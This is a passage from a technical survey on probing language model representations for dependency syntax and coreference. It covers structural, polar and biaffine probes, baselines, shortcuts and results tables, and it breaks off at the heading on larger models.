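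*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent ways to correct the estimate of mutual information. This narrows the dispute over controls and supports using one, but it does not settle how powerful the probe should be.

One reason to restrict a probe for relations between tokens to a low-rank bilinear score is that an attention head compares tokens with a score of the same form. If such a probe fails and a deeper one succeeds, the information may be present in a form that a single head could not use directly. The bilinear probe's failure would therefore be poor evidence that the information is absent, as would the deeper probe's success that attention can use it.

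Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues later proposed reporting the full trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. They train many probes, plot accuracy against complexity, and keep those that no other probe beats on both. One of their measures of complexity is how well a probe fits its training data after the labels have been shuffled. For dependency parsing, they shuffled the heads within each sentence and used a simplified biaffine parser as the probe. They summarized the resulting curve with a score, where higher is better. In English, BERT scored 0.57, fastText 0.40 and random vectors 0.39. In Marathi, BERT scored 0.25 and fastText 0.27.

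## Probing for dependency edges and labels

A dependency tree describes the grammar of a sentence as links between words. Every word except the root depends on one other word, its head, and a label names the relation between them. The root is usually the main verb. This is the tree for "Dogs chased the cats", with labels from Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme for many languages.

| Word | Head | Label | Steps from the root |
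|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | chased | subject | 1 |
| chased | none | root | 0 |
| the | cats | determiner | 2 |
| cats | chased | object | 1 |

A probe has to recover which words are linked, which word in each linked pair is the head, and which label the link has. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of links that the probe finds, regardless of direction. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the percentage of words that get the right head. The labelled attachment score (LAS) is the percentage that get both the right head and the right label.

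### Links as distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether a linear map could turn a network's word vectors into a layout of the whole tree. Their structural probe multiplies each word's vector by a matrix B and takes the squared distance

d(x, y) = ‖Bx − By‖²

as its estimate of the number of steps between the two words in the tree. For a sentence of n words, the loss is

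L = (1/n²) Σ_ij |steps(i, j) − d(x_i, x_j)|,

summed over all pairs of words. Gradient descent fits B on sentences with known trees.

Squaring the distance makes an exact fit possible. Suppose a verb has three dependents, each one step from the verb and two steps from the others. With ordinary distances, any two dependents would have to lie on opposite sides of the verb, and a third cannot be opposite both. With squared distances, the three can lie in perpendicular directions from the verb, because points one unit away in perpendicular directions have a squared distance of 2 between them. Any tree fits exactly if each link gets a direction perpendicular to all the others. For "Dogs chased the cats", this puts "chased" at (0, 0, 0), "Dogs" at (1, 0, 0), "cats" at (0, 1, 0) and "the" at (0, 1, 1).

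A real probe only approximates this layout. Suppose one fitted matrix (fit 1) maps "Dogs" to (0.9, 0, 0), "cats" to (0, 1.1, 0) and "the" to (0, 0.9, 0.8), with "chased" still at the origin. A second matrix (fit 2) differs only in mapping "the" to (0, 0.5, 0.8).

| Pair | Steps in the tree | Squared distance, fit 1 | Squared distance, fit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, chased | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| chased, cats | 1 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
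| the, cats | 1 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| chased, the | 2 | 1.45 | 0.89 |
| Dogs, cats | 2 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Dogs, the | 3 | 2.26 | 1.70 |

Hewitt and Manning turn the distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total distance that connects every word. One way to find it is to go through the pairs from nearest to farthest and keep each pair that does not close a loop. Fit 1 yields "the"–"cats", then "Dogs"–"chased", then "chased"–"cats". All three links are right, so its UUAS is 100%. Fit 2 links the words in reading order, yielding "Dogs"–"chased", "chased"–"the" and "the"–"cats". Two of these three links are right, so a probe that has learned only word order can get 67% on this sentence.

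### What the structural probe found in BERT

Hewitt and Manning (2019) report results on the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed newspaper sentences. They measure the correlation between true and predicted distances, and they exclude punctuation when computing UUAS.

| Representation | UUAS | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Words linked in reading order | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors, no context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
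| The same vectors after an untrained network | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

The untrained network is the most useful baseline. Hewitt and Manning found that its trees were mostly simple variations on reading order, and BERT-large beats the untrained network by 22.7 points. Accuracy stopped improving once B had 64 or 128 rows, so the probe needed far fewer dimensions than the 1,024 in each vector. Fitting a sentence of n words exactly takes n − 1 dimensions, so 64 are in principle enough for 65 words.

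Reviewers of Hewitt and Manning's paper suggested probing for heads directly, with a bilinear score like a parser's. Hewitt and Manning agreed that other probes would parse more accurately, but they wanted to test the stricter claim that the vector space encodes the distance between every pair of words. Their loss therefore covers every pair, and in a 20-word sentence only 19 of the 190 pairs are dependency links. Fitting the distances between words that are far apart in the tree may make the probe less accurate on some of those links.

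### Direction from depth

The structural probe cannot identify which word in a pair is the head, because the distance between them is the same in either order. "Dogs chased the cats" and "Cats chased the dogs" have trees of the same shape, and "dogs" is one step from "chased" in both, although it is the subject of the first sentence and the object of the second.

Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix, C, so that ‖Cx‖² matches a word's depth, its number of steps from the root. In a linked pair, the head is the shallower word, so this method recovers direction by comparing two depths, each read from a single token. For layer 16 of BERT-large, the depth probe correctly identified the root as the shallowest word in 90.1% of sentences.

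Kulmizev and colleagues combined the two probes in 2020 to get directed trees. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank call this method DirProbe in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (2022). It takes the shallowest word as the root and rules out any link from a deeper head to a shallower dependent. An algorithm for directed trees then finds the best tree that the remaining links can form.

One map can in principle do both jobs. In the exact layout above, the root is at the origin, so each word's squared length is already its depth. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, provide evidence that BERT's representations of distance and depth do overlap. They used the singular value decomposition B = U D V^T. U only rotates or reflects the output, which doesn't affect distances, so

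d(x, y) = ‖D V^T (x − y)‖².

V^T rotates the original space and D sets how much each rotated dimension counts. Limisiewicz and Mareček learned one rotation for several tasks and a separate D for each task, with a penalty that kept V close to orthogonal. They trained on the English Web Treebank, a collection of parsed web text. In layer 16 of BERT-large, the probe for dependency distance used 126 of the 1,024 dimensions and the probe for depth used 62, with 48 dimensions shared between them.

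Trained on distance alone, the orthogonal probe reached a UUAS of 82.47, almost the same as the ordinary structural probe's 82.29. Training it on distance and depth together lowered UUAS to 80.86 but also gave directed trees, with a UAS of 77.51.

Limisiewicz and Mareček report that the constraint makes a probe less prone to memorising. When they trained on random trees, the correlation with the training distances was 0.220 for the constrained probe and 0.242 for the ordinary one. For depth, the correlations were 0.136 and 0.206. The improvement must come from how training proceeds, because both probes can represent the same distance functions. The distance depends on B only through B^T B, and a rotation with a scaling can produce every such matrix. The improvement may therefore not hold with other optimisers or settings.

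### Labels from a single token

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues added labels in a probe called DepProbe. Every word has only one head, so its incoming link has only one label. DepProbe therefore treats the label as a property of the dependent and reads it from that word's vector with a linear classifier,

P(label | x) = softmax(Lx),

where L has one row for each of 37 labels. A structural probe supplies the distances. This version uses ordinary distance, although Hewitt and Manning had found that squared distance consistently worked better.

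To build the tree, DepProbe starts with the word most likely to have the label "root". It then repeatedly finds the unattached word closest to any word in the tree and attaches it to that word, which becomes its head. With the distances from fit 1 and "chased" as the root, it would attach "Dogs", then "cats", then "the" under "cats". The direction of the links therefore depends only on the root. If DepProbe started from "cats" instead, the link between "chased" and "cats" would reverse, while the other two would keep their direction. In general, a wrong root reverses only the links on the path between it and the true root.

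Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested DepProbe on treebanks in 13 languages, using the multilingual version of BERT (mBERT). The last row shows results for a parser that uses Dozat and Manning's biaffine score. Training this parser also updated mBERT's weights. The scores are averages across languages.

| Method | Trained parameters | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirProbe | 197,000 | 70 | – |
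| DepProbe | 127,000 | 67 | 60 |
| Biaffine parser, mBERT trained too | 183 million | 91 | 88 |

On English development data, the label classifier alone was about 86% accurate at layer 7. Much of this may reflect the identity or part of speech of the dependent, because a word like "the" is nearly always a determiner. DepProbe came close to the full parser on labels for function words, which belong to small, fixed classes, and did worst on labels for whole clauses. Accuracy on the label for linking verbs also fits this explanation. It was 85% in English, where the label nearly always goes to "be", and 65% in Japanese, where more words can have it. But DepProbe also identified many subjects correctly, and to a lesser extent objects. Part of speech alone cannot tell these apart, because both are usually nouns.

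Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) tested whether mBERT represents a relation similarly in different languages by fitting structural probes in 12 languages. They subtracted the dependent's vector from the head's after the linear map, and found that the differences clustered by Universal Dependencies label, although they had not trained the map on labels. These clusters are weaker evidence about pairs than they may appear, because any linear readout of a difference is an additive score. If determiners and nouns each occupy their own region, every noun-minus-determiner difference will point in roughly the same direction, even when the two words are in different phrases.

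### Labels and direction from the angle

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) turned this observation into a training objective in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*. Their polar probe learns one matrix B for all three parts of the task. The distance between two words' vectors indicates whether the words are linked, and the direction of the difference between the vectors indicates the label and which word is the head.

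Let s be the head's vector minus the dependent's for one link, and let s′ be the same for another. The angle loss is the average over pairs of links of

(cos(Bs, Bs′) − same)²,

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and "same" is 1 if the two links have the same label and 0 otherwise. It pulls links with the same label into line and makes links with different labels perpendicular. The full loss adds this, multiplied by 10, to the structural probe's distance loss.

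After training, each label c gets a prototype V_c, the sum of its difference vectors mapped by B. For a linked pair x and y, the probe predicts the label with the largest |cos(B(x − y), V_c)|. It predicts x as the head if that label's cosine is positive and y if it is negative.

Suppose the prototype for subjects is (−1, 0, 0), which is "chased" minus "Dogs" in the exact layout. If the probe receives the pair as "Dogs" minus "chased", the difference is (1, 0, 0) and its cosine with the prototype is −1. The cosine's absolute value selects the label "subject", and its negative sign marks the second word, "chased", as the head.

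In the polar probe, only the distance part contains a product of the two token vectors, as a bilinear score does. For a given pair, the length of B(x − y) is the same for every label, so the choice of label depends only on V_c·Bx − V_c·By divided by the length of V_c. Each word therefore has one number per label, and the probe picks the label on which the two words differ most.

The two losses also conflict whenever a sentence repeats a label. For example, "The dogs chased the cats" has two determiner links, which the distance loss requires to be perpendicular and the angle loss requires to be parallel. If both are parallel and of length 1, and the other links fit exactly, the squared distance between the two determiners is 2, but they are four steps apart in the tree. No matrix can satisfy both losses exactly on such a sentence, so the weight of 10 sets the compromise between them.

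Diego-Simón and colleagues trained their probe on 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank. They tested the angles by using the area under the ROC curve to measure how reliably links with the same label had more similar directions than links with different labels.

| Vectors | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Polar probe | 95% |
| Network's own vectors, no probe | 80% |
| Structural probe | 74% |
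| Polar probe on an untrained network | 50% |

They suggest that the network's own vectors do well because words with the same part of speech cluster together. The structural probe may score lower because the losses conflict. Fitting distances pushes apart links that have the same label in the same sentence.

At layer 16, the polar probe's LAS was 70.2 for BERT-large, 62.9 for Llama-2-7B and 60.6 for Mistral-7B. BERT-large is the oldest of the three, although the abstract describes the code as increasingly precise in the latest models. The difference may arise because Llama and Mistral are causal models. Their vector for "Dogs" cannot reflect the verb that follows, whereas BERT's can, although the paper describes Llama's and Mistral's vectors as depending on the whole sequence.

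### Comparison with a biaffine edge probe

A probe can also score each possible head directly instead of predicting distances. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe found the right head for 89.0% of words in ELMo's first layer, where the structural probe's UUAS was 77.0, although the two scores are not strictly comparable. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) made a closer comparison in *Sort by Structure*. They trained DepProbe and a biaffine parsing head on the same frozen mBERT, using the same treebanks, and also trained the parser together with mBERT. The scores are LAS on development data.

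| Language | DepProbe, mBERT frozen | Biaffine head, mBERT frozen | Biaffine parser, mBERT trained too |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64.5 | 74 | 90.0 |
| Arabic | 54.8 | 65 | 83.5 |
| Korean | 46.6 | 58 | 83.8 |
| Ancient Greek | 41.6 | 46 | 73.1 |
| Average of nine languages | 54.2 | 63.1 | 85.3 |

The biaffine head scored about 9 points higher than DepProbe on average, and training mBERT as well added another 22. Only the first gain could be evidence about mBERT's own representations. The biaffine head differs from DepProbe in its asymmetric score, its loss and its non-linear layers, and any of these could have contributed to that gain. The comparison also had no control task, so some of the gain may come from the larger head learning to parse by itself.

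Scores in the last column are a poor guide to those in the second, as the results for RemBERT show. RemBERT is a multilingual model with a different design for its input embeddings. For English, it had the best fully trained parser of the three multilingual models, at 92.2, but the worst score with a frozen biaffine head, at 56. DepProbe scored only 41.6 on it. A model can therefore be a good starting point for training a parser even when probes recover little syntax from its vectors beforehand.

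*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) uses a head-word probe that falls between the two approaches. It measures the distance between two words after a linear map, but it is trained with a parser's loss to pick each word's head from all the other words and a root marker. Such a probe can recover direction even though its score is symmetric. If each word's nearest candidate is taken as its head, "cats" must be closer to "chased" than to "the", and "chased" must be closer to the root marker than to either noun. Links must therefore get longer with each step away from the root. Fit 1 has the correct spanning tree but fails this test, because "cats" is closer to "the" (0.68) than to "chased" (1.21).

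The head-word probe's UAS was generally higher than the UUAS of the structural and orthogonal probes, even though UAS is the stricter score. This suggests that the choice of loss accounts for some of the structural probe's disadvantage. The evidence is indirect, since the head-word probe's score included punctuation and the other two scores did not.

### Word meaning

These probes might be using word meaning instead of syntax. In "Dogs chased the cats", knowing that dogs chase things is enough to link "Dogs" to "chased". Jabberwocky sentences remove this cue by keeping English grammar but replacing the words with invented ones. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained two probes on normal sentences and tested them on Jabberwocky sentences, using BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With one probe, the average UUAS of the BERT-type models fell by 15.4 points.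 With the other, BERT's advantage over a baseline shrank by 53%.

So a substantial part of the score on normal text depends on familiar words. The 15.4-point drop combines any effect of meaning with two other effects, so it doesn't prove that the probe was reading meaning. The network may build a worse representation of the grammar when it cannot recognise the invented words. Familiar words also reveal their part of speech, which is a legitimate clue to syntax.

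Two other results suggest that the probes do not rely on meaning. In Limisiewicz and Mareček's joint probe at layer 16, dependency distance used 126 dimensions and hypernymy distance used 131, with none in common. About 16 would have overlapped if the dimensions had been chosen independently. However, hypernymy is only one aspect of meaning. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found that a word's predictability from its context made little difference to probe accuracy in BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They infer that probes should generalise well to nonsensical sentences. This may hold for odd combinations of real words, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's results are evidence against extending it to invented words, because the words themselves are unfamiliar.

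A useful baseline is to probe the network's input embeddings, which identify each word without its context. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) does this with DepProbe on mBERT. It also uses two randomised copies of the network, one of which keeps the trained embeddings, as Hewitt and Liang's untrained version of ELMo did.

### Word order

It is harder to rule out that a probe relies on word position, because most dependency links are short. In the 13 treebanks that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used, the median link spans 2 words and only 6.7% span more than 10, so long links have little effect on an overall score. Limisiewicz and Mareček also found that the dimensions selected for dependency distance and for distance in the sentence had 23 in common, when about 9 would be expected if the two sets were chosen independently.

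Diego-Simón and colleagues (2025) separated position from structure by generating 80,000 sentences in which one factor changes at a time. To lengthen a link without adding nouns, they put adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A gap of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's.

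Nesting caused errors even when the words were adjacent. In "The cat that the fox chases moves", the inner subject "fox" is right next to its verb, but accuracy fell with more levels of nesting. On these sentences, the trained probes did no better than distances between the network's own vectors. In web text, the probes' advantage over those raw distances also disappeared for links whose head was ten steps from the root.

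The probes also made errors when a noun came between the subject and the verb. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", they tended to link the verb to "cat". These errors were more common when the two nouns agreed in number, which suggests that the probes use more than position, since word order is the same whether or not the nouns agree.

Researchers who probe for dependency edges should report accuracy separately for each link length, along with the score of a baseline that links adjacent words in reading order. Sentences with a second noun next to the verb are a better test because the baseline links the wrong words there.

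### Newer language models

Researchers have probed many models besides BERT, but mostly small ones. Agarwal and colleagues trained their probes on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Before probing, they subtracted each word's input embedding from its vector at the chosen layer to reduce the influence of word meaning. For most models, the probes scored highest at a layer in the first half of the network. In T5-3B, an encoder–decoder model, most layers scored low, but layer 13 had a UUAS above 70. A model's probe score did not predict how well it distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

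Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the causal models in both polar-probe studies, date from 2023. These results support the claim that a linear map can recover many dependency links in small and medium-sized networks, but they do not establish how accurate the same probes would be on much larger models.

### Does it matter which way the network reads?

Arthanari, Chang and colleagues studied a different question about asymmetry in *Directional Contextual Representations for Dependency Relations*, an August 2026 preprint. They trained small bidirectional LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence once in each direction. Each token i gets a forward vector F_i, which depends only on the words up to i, and a backward vector B_i, which depends only on the words from i onwards. The researchers then tested which combinations of these vectors best indicate whether two tokens are linked. Half the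 pairs were real links and half were random pairs from the same sentences.

| Vectors for tokens i and j | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forward and forward | 93.6% |
| Backward and backward | 93.5% |
| Forward for i, backward for j | 90.5% |
| Backward for i, forward for j | 85.9% |

Mixing directions did worse. The gap between the first and third rows grew from 2.3 points for tokens one or two words apart to 5.4 points for tokens more than 20 words apart. The overall gap was similar on a second English treebank. When the experimenters froze the network and trained only new classifiers, 93% of the gap remained. They consider the cause only partly explained.

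Two features of the design could explain much of the gap. First, the classifier's input included the two vectors' coordinate-by-coordinate product and absolute difference. Like a diagonal score, these need matching information to be in the same coordinate of both vectors. This is likely for two forward vectors, which come from the same part of the network, but nothing ensures it for a forward and a backward vector. A learned relation matrix could align them, but the preprint did not test one. Second, if i comes before j, F_i and B_j leave out every word between the two tokens, whereas with two forward vectors, the later one covers those words. The number of missing words grows with distance, as the gap did.

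The preprint adds little on the asymmetry between head and dependent, because its "direction" is the direction of reading and its task was to detect a link, whichever word was the head. Its networks were also trained on the dependency task, with part-of-speech tags as input, so the accuracies don't show what a language model learns from text alone. The question of how to compare forward and backward states hardly arises for causal language models, which have only forward states. It matters more for models like ELMo, which keep the two separate. A probe of such a model should use a full or low-rank matrix that can compare coordinates across the forward and backward halves of the vectors.

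## Probing for coreference

Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same entity. In "Maria Lopez opened the clinic in May. The doctor had waited two years for her licence", "Maria Lopez", "The doctor" and "her" refer to the same person. Each of these expressions is a mention, and all the mentions of an entity form a chain. In *Anaphora and Coreference Resolution*, Sukthanker and colleagues (2018) distinguish coreference from anaphora, in which an expression points back to an earlier one, as pronouns usually do.

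Coreference links spans of one or more words, which can be in different sentences, whereas a dependency links two words in the same sentence. Coreference is symmetric, unlike a dependency, so a probe for it can use a symmetric relation matrix. It is also transitive, so if "Maria Lopez" corefers with "The doctor" and "The doctor" with "her", then "Maria Lopez" corefers with "her".

A mention can corefer with many others, whereas a word has only one syntactic head. A chain of k mentions contains k(k − 1)/2 coreferent pairs, so a person with 20 mentions supplies 190 pairs and a person with two supplies one. The main characters of long texts can therefore dominate a data set. Pairs from one chain also share vectors, so all the pairs from a document should go on the same side of the train-test split.

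### From spans to vectors

A pairwise probe needs one vector per mention. In the table, e_i to e_j are the token representations of a span, and the last column describes what a bilinear score compares when both mention vectors come from that method.

| Method | Span vector | What a bilinear score compares |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | e_j | The two last tokens |
| Average | Mean of e_i to e_j | Every token pair, with equal weight |
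| Attention pooling | Σ a_k e_k, where a = softmax(v·e_k) and v is learned | Every token pair, with learned weights |
| Max pooling | Largest value in each coordinate | A non-linear summary of each span |
| Endpoints | e_i and e_j end to end | First and last tokens, in all four combinations |
| Sum and difference | e_j + e_i and e_j − e_i end to end | The same as endpoints |

The last two methods are equivalent for a bilinear probe because an invertible linear map turns one vector into the other, and M can absorb that map. Any difference between their scores must come from training.

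Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations*, compared all of these methods except the last token alone on eight frozen models (BERT and its relatives). They also tested a shorter vector built from parts of the two endpoints. Attention and max pooling did best at deciding whether two spans corefer. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this to endpoints missing the span's head word, such as "president" in "the former president of France". Endpoints did well at deciding whether a span is a mention at all. Across their tasks, the choice of span vector mattered more than the choice of model.

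Coreference systems often combine several ways of representing a span. *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution* (2017) concatenates the vectors of the span's first and last tokens, an attention-weighted average over its tokens, and a feature for its length.

### Edge probing and coreference arcs

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, which uses one probe design for many relations between spans. The probe reduces each token representation to 256 numbers, applies attention pooling within each span, concatenates the two span vectors and passes them to a network with a hidden layer. The hidden layer lets the probe compare the two mentions, but the score is not bilinear and can change if the mentions are swapped.

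The coreference pairs came from OntoNotes, a collection of annotated news, web and other texts. Both mentions in each pair were in the same sentence, and the false pairs were all those that the annotators had not marked as coreferent. There were about 248,000 training pairs and 40,000 test pairs.

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, called their version coreference arc prediction. They represented each word by its last piece and gave a linear classifier the two vectors and their coordinate-by-coordinate product:

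s(x, y) = a·x + c·y + Σ m_i x_i y_i + b.

This is a biaffine score with a diagonal matrix. For each true pair, a false one was made by replacing the earlier word with a random earlier word from another coreference chain, so half of the pairs were true.

The table gives F1 for Tenney and colleagues and the reported score, out of 100, for Liu and colleagues. "No context" means the model's input vectors. "With context" means a learned mixture of layers in the first study and the best contextual layer in the second.

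| Model | Edge probing, no context | Edge probing, with context | Arc prediction, no context | Arc prediction, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 75.3 | 84.0 | 72.9 | 71.3 |
| GPT | 71.8 | 86.3 | 72.6 | 76.1 |
| BERT-base | 74.9 | 90.2 | 74.9 | 76.9 |
| BERT-large | 75.7 | 91.4 | 73.8 | 81.1 |

The two studies used different pairs and metrics, so only the gains from context are worth comparing. Context added 8.7 to 15.7 points in edge probing but at most 7.4 in arc prediction, where ELMo's contextual layers did worse than its input vectors. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models captured little transferable information about coreference. But the larger gains in edge probing suggest that their probe missed some of this information because it could compare only matching coordinates, so a low-rank matrix would have been a better test.

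The edge-probing scores also have a weakness. Voita and Titov's results for untrained ELMo suggest that the probe's hidden-layer network can learn much of the task itself.

In BERT-large, coreference arc prediction worked best at layer 21 of 24, four layers after the best layer for predicting dependency links in the Penn Treebank. Someone who chooses a layer by its syntax score may therefore miss the best layer for coreference.

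### Finding a pronoun's antecedent

Pronouns are a useful test because their form reveals little about which entity they refer to. Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020), in *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*, probed two language models trained on the same Wikipedia text. One was TransformerXL, a transformer with 151 million parameters, and the other was an LSTM. For each pronoun in OntoNotes, the probe had to choose an antecedent from the previous 60 tokens. It mapped each vector h to

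o = ReLU(Wh + b),

took the dot product of the pronoun's o with each candidate's, and applied a softmax. Both tokens go through the same W, so the score is symmetric. It would also be bilinear, apart from linear terms, without the ReLU.

| Method | Accuracy, LSTM | Accuracy, TransformerXL |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest annotated mention | 56.1 | 56.1 |
| Token with the same form as the pronoun | 61.3 | 61.3 |
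| Most similar vector, no probe | 41.7 | 48.5 |
| Probe | 64.8 | 75.9 |

The first two rows show results for rules that don't use the models. The probe on TransformerXL beat the better of these rules by 14.6 points. It was trained on only 4,949 pronouns, which limited how much it could memorise.

A pronoun can have several correct antecedents, so the ordinary softmax loss needs a change. Sorodoc and colleagues divided the target probability equally among all the correct tokens. *Generalizing Natural Language Analysis through Span-relation Representations* (2019) maximises their total probability, since a mention can link to any correct antecedent. If a probe gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, the total-probability loss is −ln 0.95, or 0.05. With equal targets, the cross-entropy is 1.55, and its minimum is 0.69. Equal targets therefore train the probe to find every mention,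 including distant ones, while the total-probability loss can be low even if the probe finds only the easiest.

A second experiment tested pairs of pronouns from anywhere in a document. The probe applied a linear map to both vectors and scored each pair by the cosine between the results. Among pairs with the same pronoun and at the same distance, coreferring pairs scored higher on average. But scores fell quickly with distance. Nearby pronouns for different people scored higher than distant pronouns for the same person, so no single threshold could separate the chains.

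### Matching is not always transitive

Thresholding a bilinear score can give inconsistent coreference links even when every token pair gets a sensible score. For example, if three mentions have vectors a = (1, 0), b = (0.8, 0.6) and c = (0.28, 0.96), a dot product with a threshold of 0.5 links a to b and b to c, but not a to c.

| Pair | Score | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.80 | yes |
| b, c | 0.80 | yes |
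| a, c | 0.28 | no |

The three answers cannot all be right if "accepted" means "same entity". The vectors have length 1, and each is about 37 degrees from the next, within the 60 degrees that the threshold allows. The first and third are about 74 degrees apart, which is over the limit. In general, if two scores between unit vectors are at least t, where t is positive, the third can be as low as 2t² − 1. This is below t for every threshold under 1, so raising the threshold does not guarantee consistency.

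The score therefore measures whether two mentions are similar enough in the directions that M compares. High similarity implies that they refer to the same entity only if the network gives mentions of one entity nearly the same representation and keeps the representations of different entities well apart. One can test this directly by taking all triples of mentions in which the probe accepts two pairs and counting how often it also accepts the third pair.

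Clustering resolves the contradictions by assigning every mention to exactly one group. Suppose an algorithm has already joined a and b and must decide whether to add c.

| Rule | Score for adding c | Clusters at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best link to the group | 0.80 | {a, b, c} |
| Average link | 0.54 | {a, b, c} |
| Worst link | 0.28 | {a, b} and {c} |

The best-link rule is the simplest, but one false link can merge two chains. If each chain has five mentions, the merger creates 25 false pairs. The rule can also join two mentions that the probe correctly rejected as a pair. For example, a probe might match "Mr Lopez" with "Lopez" and "Lopez" with "she", but correctly reject "Mr Lopez" with "she". The best-link rule would put all three in one cluster. The worst-link rule avoids this, but its result can depend on which pair it joins first.

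Clustering always produces transitive links, so their consistency is not evidence about the network. The pair scores and the check on triples should use the probe's output from before clustering.

### Shortcuts

A probe can often predict coreference from the form or position of the mentions. Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021), in *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, tested simple rules on the OntoNotes pairs. Always answering "no" was right for 78.33% of them, while their probe on BERT-base scored 81.2. A rule that labels two mentions coreferent when their words are identical scored 70.23.

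They describe the probe as a single linear layer on the two concatenated span vectors. If so, its score is a sum of separate terms for each mention, with no term that compares them, which may explain why the probe did barely better than always answering "no".

Because true pairs are rare, overall probe scores also hid a difference between models. Ray Choudhury and colleagues trained all of one copy of BERT on questions that require coreference, and trained only the answer layer of another copy. The first reached an F1 of 69.5 on the questions and the second 10.2, but their coreference probe scores were 83.1 and 81.7. In a separate analysis, the probe on their best fine-tuned model scored 13.3 points higher on true pairs than the probe on the original BERT and 1.2 points lower on false pairs, but only 1.9 points higher overall. Probing studies should therefore report accuracy on true and false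 pairs separately.

A control task for coreference can assign a random label to each pair of word types. For example, it might label "she" and "president" a match in every text, whether or not they refer to the same person. So a task with two labels can have a control task, although Ray Choudhury and colleagues argue that it cannot, because the control could only swap "yes" and "no".

The following texts each set one shortcut against the right answer.

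| Shortcut | Text | True pair | False pair that the shortcut favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated head word | "The old bridge closed when the new bridge opened. The Victorian structure is now a footpath." | The old bridge, The Victorian structure | The old bridge, the new bridge |
| Gender and number | "Maria was asleep when Julia rang to say she had missed the train." | Julia, she | Maria, she |
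| Distance | "Maria founded the clinic in 1990. It has treated thousands of patients since then and has moved twice. She retired when her sister fell ill." | Maria, She | She, her sister |
| Most recent mention | "Maria visited Julia in hospital and then she drove home." | Maria, she | Julia, she |

The second and fourth texts together test whether a probe just picks the most recently mentioned woman, since such a probe would pass the second and fail the fourth. The third text separates distance from recency, because Maria is the most recently mentioned woman before "She" but is 17 words away.

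Agreement in gender and number is a legitimate clue to coreference, but it can't distinguish between candidates that share both. Sorodoc and colleagues found that their TransformerXL probe was 81.8% accurate when no pronoun in the window referred to another entity. Accuracy fell to 48.6% when a pronoun for another entity had the same gender as the target, and to 49.1% when it was the same word. Choosing at random among the pronouns in the window would have given 15.7% and 20.3% respectively, so the probe still had some information beyond agreement.

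#### When only the context decides

Winograd-style pairs remove most of these clues. Tenney and colleagues give the example "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", in which "they" refers to the characters. Both candidates are plural, and only the meaning of the sentence shows which one is correct. With equal numbers of true and false pairs, guessing gives a score of about 50.

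| Model | No context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| GPT | 51.7 | 53.8 |
| BERT-base | 54.3 | 54.9 |
| BERT-large | 53.0 | 61.4 |

BERT-large is the only model with a noticeable gain, and its margin of error is about 6 points. Individual runs ranged from the mid-50s to the high 60s. Its much higher score of 91.4 on OntoNotes suggests that much of the OntoNotes performance comes from easier clues. But the Winograd probe had only about 1,800 training pairs, under a hundredth of the OntoNotes number, so it may also have had too little data to learn the relation. Training on OntoNotes and testing on Winograd pairs would help separate these explanations.

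GPT's score may also be due to the fact that it processes text from left to right, so a token's vector can't depend on later tokens. If a second version of the example ended "because they want to be amused", "they" would mean the audiences. The two versions would be identical up to "want", so GPT would produce the same vectors for "Characters", "audiences" and "they" in both. Any probe on those three tokens must then give the same answer for both versions and get one wrong.

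For causal models, the deciding words must come before the pronoun:

- "Anna lent Beth a book. To get it back, she phoned her."
- "Anna lent Beth a book. To give it back, she phoned her."

"She" refers to Anna in the first text and Beth in the second. In a causal model, the vectors at "Anna" and "Beth" are the same in both texts, while the vector at "she" can differ. An additive score ranks Anna and Beth in the same order in both texts, so it gets exactly one text right unless their scores tie. A bilinear score can get both right if (she₁ − she₂)^T M (Anna − Beth) is positive and large enough to outweigh any general bias toward one name. In a bidirectional model such as BERT, the names' vectors can also depend on later words, so an additive score might succeed.

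### Larger language models

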